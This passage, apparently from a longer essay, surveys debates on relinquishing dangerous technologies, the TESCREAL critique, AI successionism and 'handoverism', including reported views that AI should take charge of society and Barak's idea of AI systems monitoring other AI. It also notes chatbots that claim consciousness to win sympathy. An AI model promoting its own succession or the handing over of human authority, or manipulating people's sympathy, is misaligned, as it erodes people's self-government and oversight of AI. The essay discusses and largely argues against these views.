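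Joy worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics. Their products might copy themselves, so one mistake could spread. These technologies also depend more on knowledge than on rare materials, so a small group could do the kind of damage that once required a government with a nuclear programme. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. Countries would have to inspect one another's laboratories, and scientists would take an oath not to work on weapons of mass destruction.

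Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* by asking whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. He also argued that only a totalitarian state could enforce a broad ban, and that the work would continue in secret among less responsible people, leaving everyone else without defences. But he accepted narrower limits, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. For instance, he agreed that nobody should build tiny machines that can reproduce by themselves in the natural environment.

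The disagreement is therefore partly about how much to give up. Kurzweil's point about cancer is a strong argument against abandoning genetics but a weaker one for building machines that surpass us at everything, because we could use more limited software to look for cancer drugs. He also mostly discusses accidents and misuse, whereas Joy was afraid of what would happen if the robots worked exactly as Moravec hoped.

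History gives some support to both men. In 1972 governments agreed to give up biological weapons, which shows that countries can renounce a whole class of technology. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. In 2010 the legal scholar John McGinnis argued that a ban on human-level AI would be even harder to verify, because the research also has ordinary uses and is easy to hide.

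### Gebru and Torres

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the whole tradition behind these hopes in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in 2024. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
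2. Transhumanism grew out of that movement. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was also president of the British Eugenics Society.
3. The later movements kept the goal of creating superior beings, along with a habit of ranking people by intelligence.
4. Their members helped to found and fund the companies that are trying to build AGI.
5. This work already harms people, for example by exploiting low-paid workers and concentrating power, while its promised benefits are speculative.

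They add that AGI has no defined purpose, so engineers can't test whether it does its job safely. They prefer systems built for particular tasks.

Defenders of transhumanism say that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything. In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh responded to earlier versions of the argument by comparing it to a conspiracy theory and pointing to a long tradition of left-wing futurism. *Transhumanism and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects to how critics portray people in AI safety. It says that technophiles created the field because they wanted to build highly intelligent AI without disaster, and that nobody calls an engineer "anti-bridge" for making sure a bridge doesn't collapse.

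The history matters less than Gebru and Torres suggest. Although Huxley was a eugenicist, someone today can want better memory for anyone who chooses it and oppose all compulsion. Bundling these views together also obscures the disagreement that matters most here. The bundle would include both Yudkowsky and Faggella, but Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligent machines because he thinks they would kill everyone.

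Their complaint about ranking is harder to dismiss when it comes to succession. Faggella, whom Kulveit quotes, looks forward to a being "above man as man is above rodents". He ranks beings by worth and argues that the lower should make way for the higher. Most of the people who would judge the successor worthy also want to build it.

### The dispute since 2025

Many people who build AI know the argument that it could end badly, but they also want to think of themselves as good people. Kulveit thinks successionism may spread partly because it removes this tension by making the replacement of humanity seem heroic, or at least inevitable. He also expects AI systems to help spread such ideas, since chatbots that claim to be conscious can win people's sympathy.

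This may well be true, but it doesn't show that successionism is wrong. A comforting belief can be correct, and people could also reject successionism because they find it upsetting. Kulveit accepts that he is mostly explaining why the idea spreads, and he puts his direct objections in an appendix. One is that humans, individually and together, could become much wiser. If a wiser humanity later decided to hand over to machines, that would be very different from losing control to them in a commercial race.

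In November 2026 the argument turned to a milder idea that critics call handoverism, the view that humans should let AI systems take charge, whether or not humanity dies out. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule us permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but he couldn't see any other option after superintelligence, and it was much better than everyone dying. After three weeks of living in San Francisco, Teslo had already found that many people there thought this way.

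Two weeks later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute between companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Mills's sources said that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humans should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, publicly rejected giving AI control of society, and Altman had called for humans to keep authority over the future.

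Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied holding the view. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz reproduces the statement and says it matches everything else Amodei has said in public. The closest Mowshowitz could find to a counterexample was a company slide from 2023. The unnamed sources and the rival executives may both have had reasons to make Anthropic look bad, and Amodei's denial doesn't show what his employees believe.

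Amodei says that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, people should not give up self-government for efficiency. He thinks the same reasoning applies "word for word" to government by AI. This argument would count against even a worthy successor, unless people had chosen it and could still change their minds, because it doesn't depend on humans being wiser than machines or on machines lacking consciousness.

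It is less clear how people would keep control. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, suggests using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others, which would require a limit on how fast AI improves. Mowshowitz notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce such a limit. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have no real plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

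Such a ban is close to what Joy proposed in 2000, though it would cover one technology instead of three. Kurzweil's objection that the work would continue elsewhere still applies, but a ban might be easier to check than McGinnis expected, because training the most capable systems now takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide. If computing keeps getting cheaper, as Kurzweil expects, a ban will become harder to check every year.
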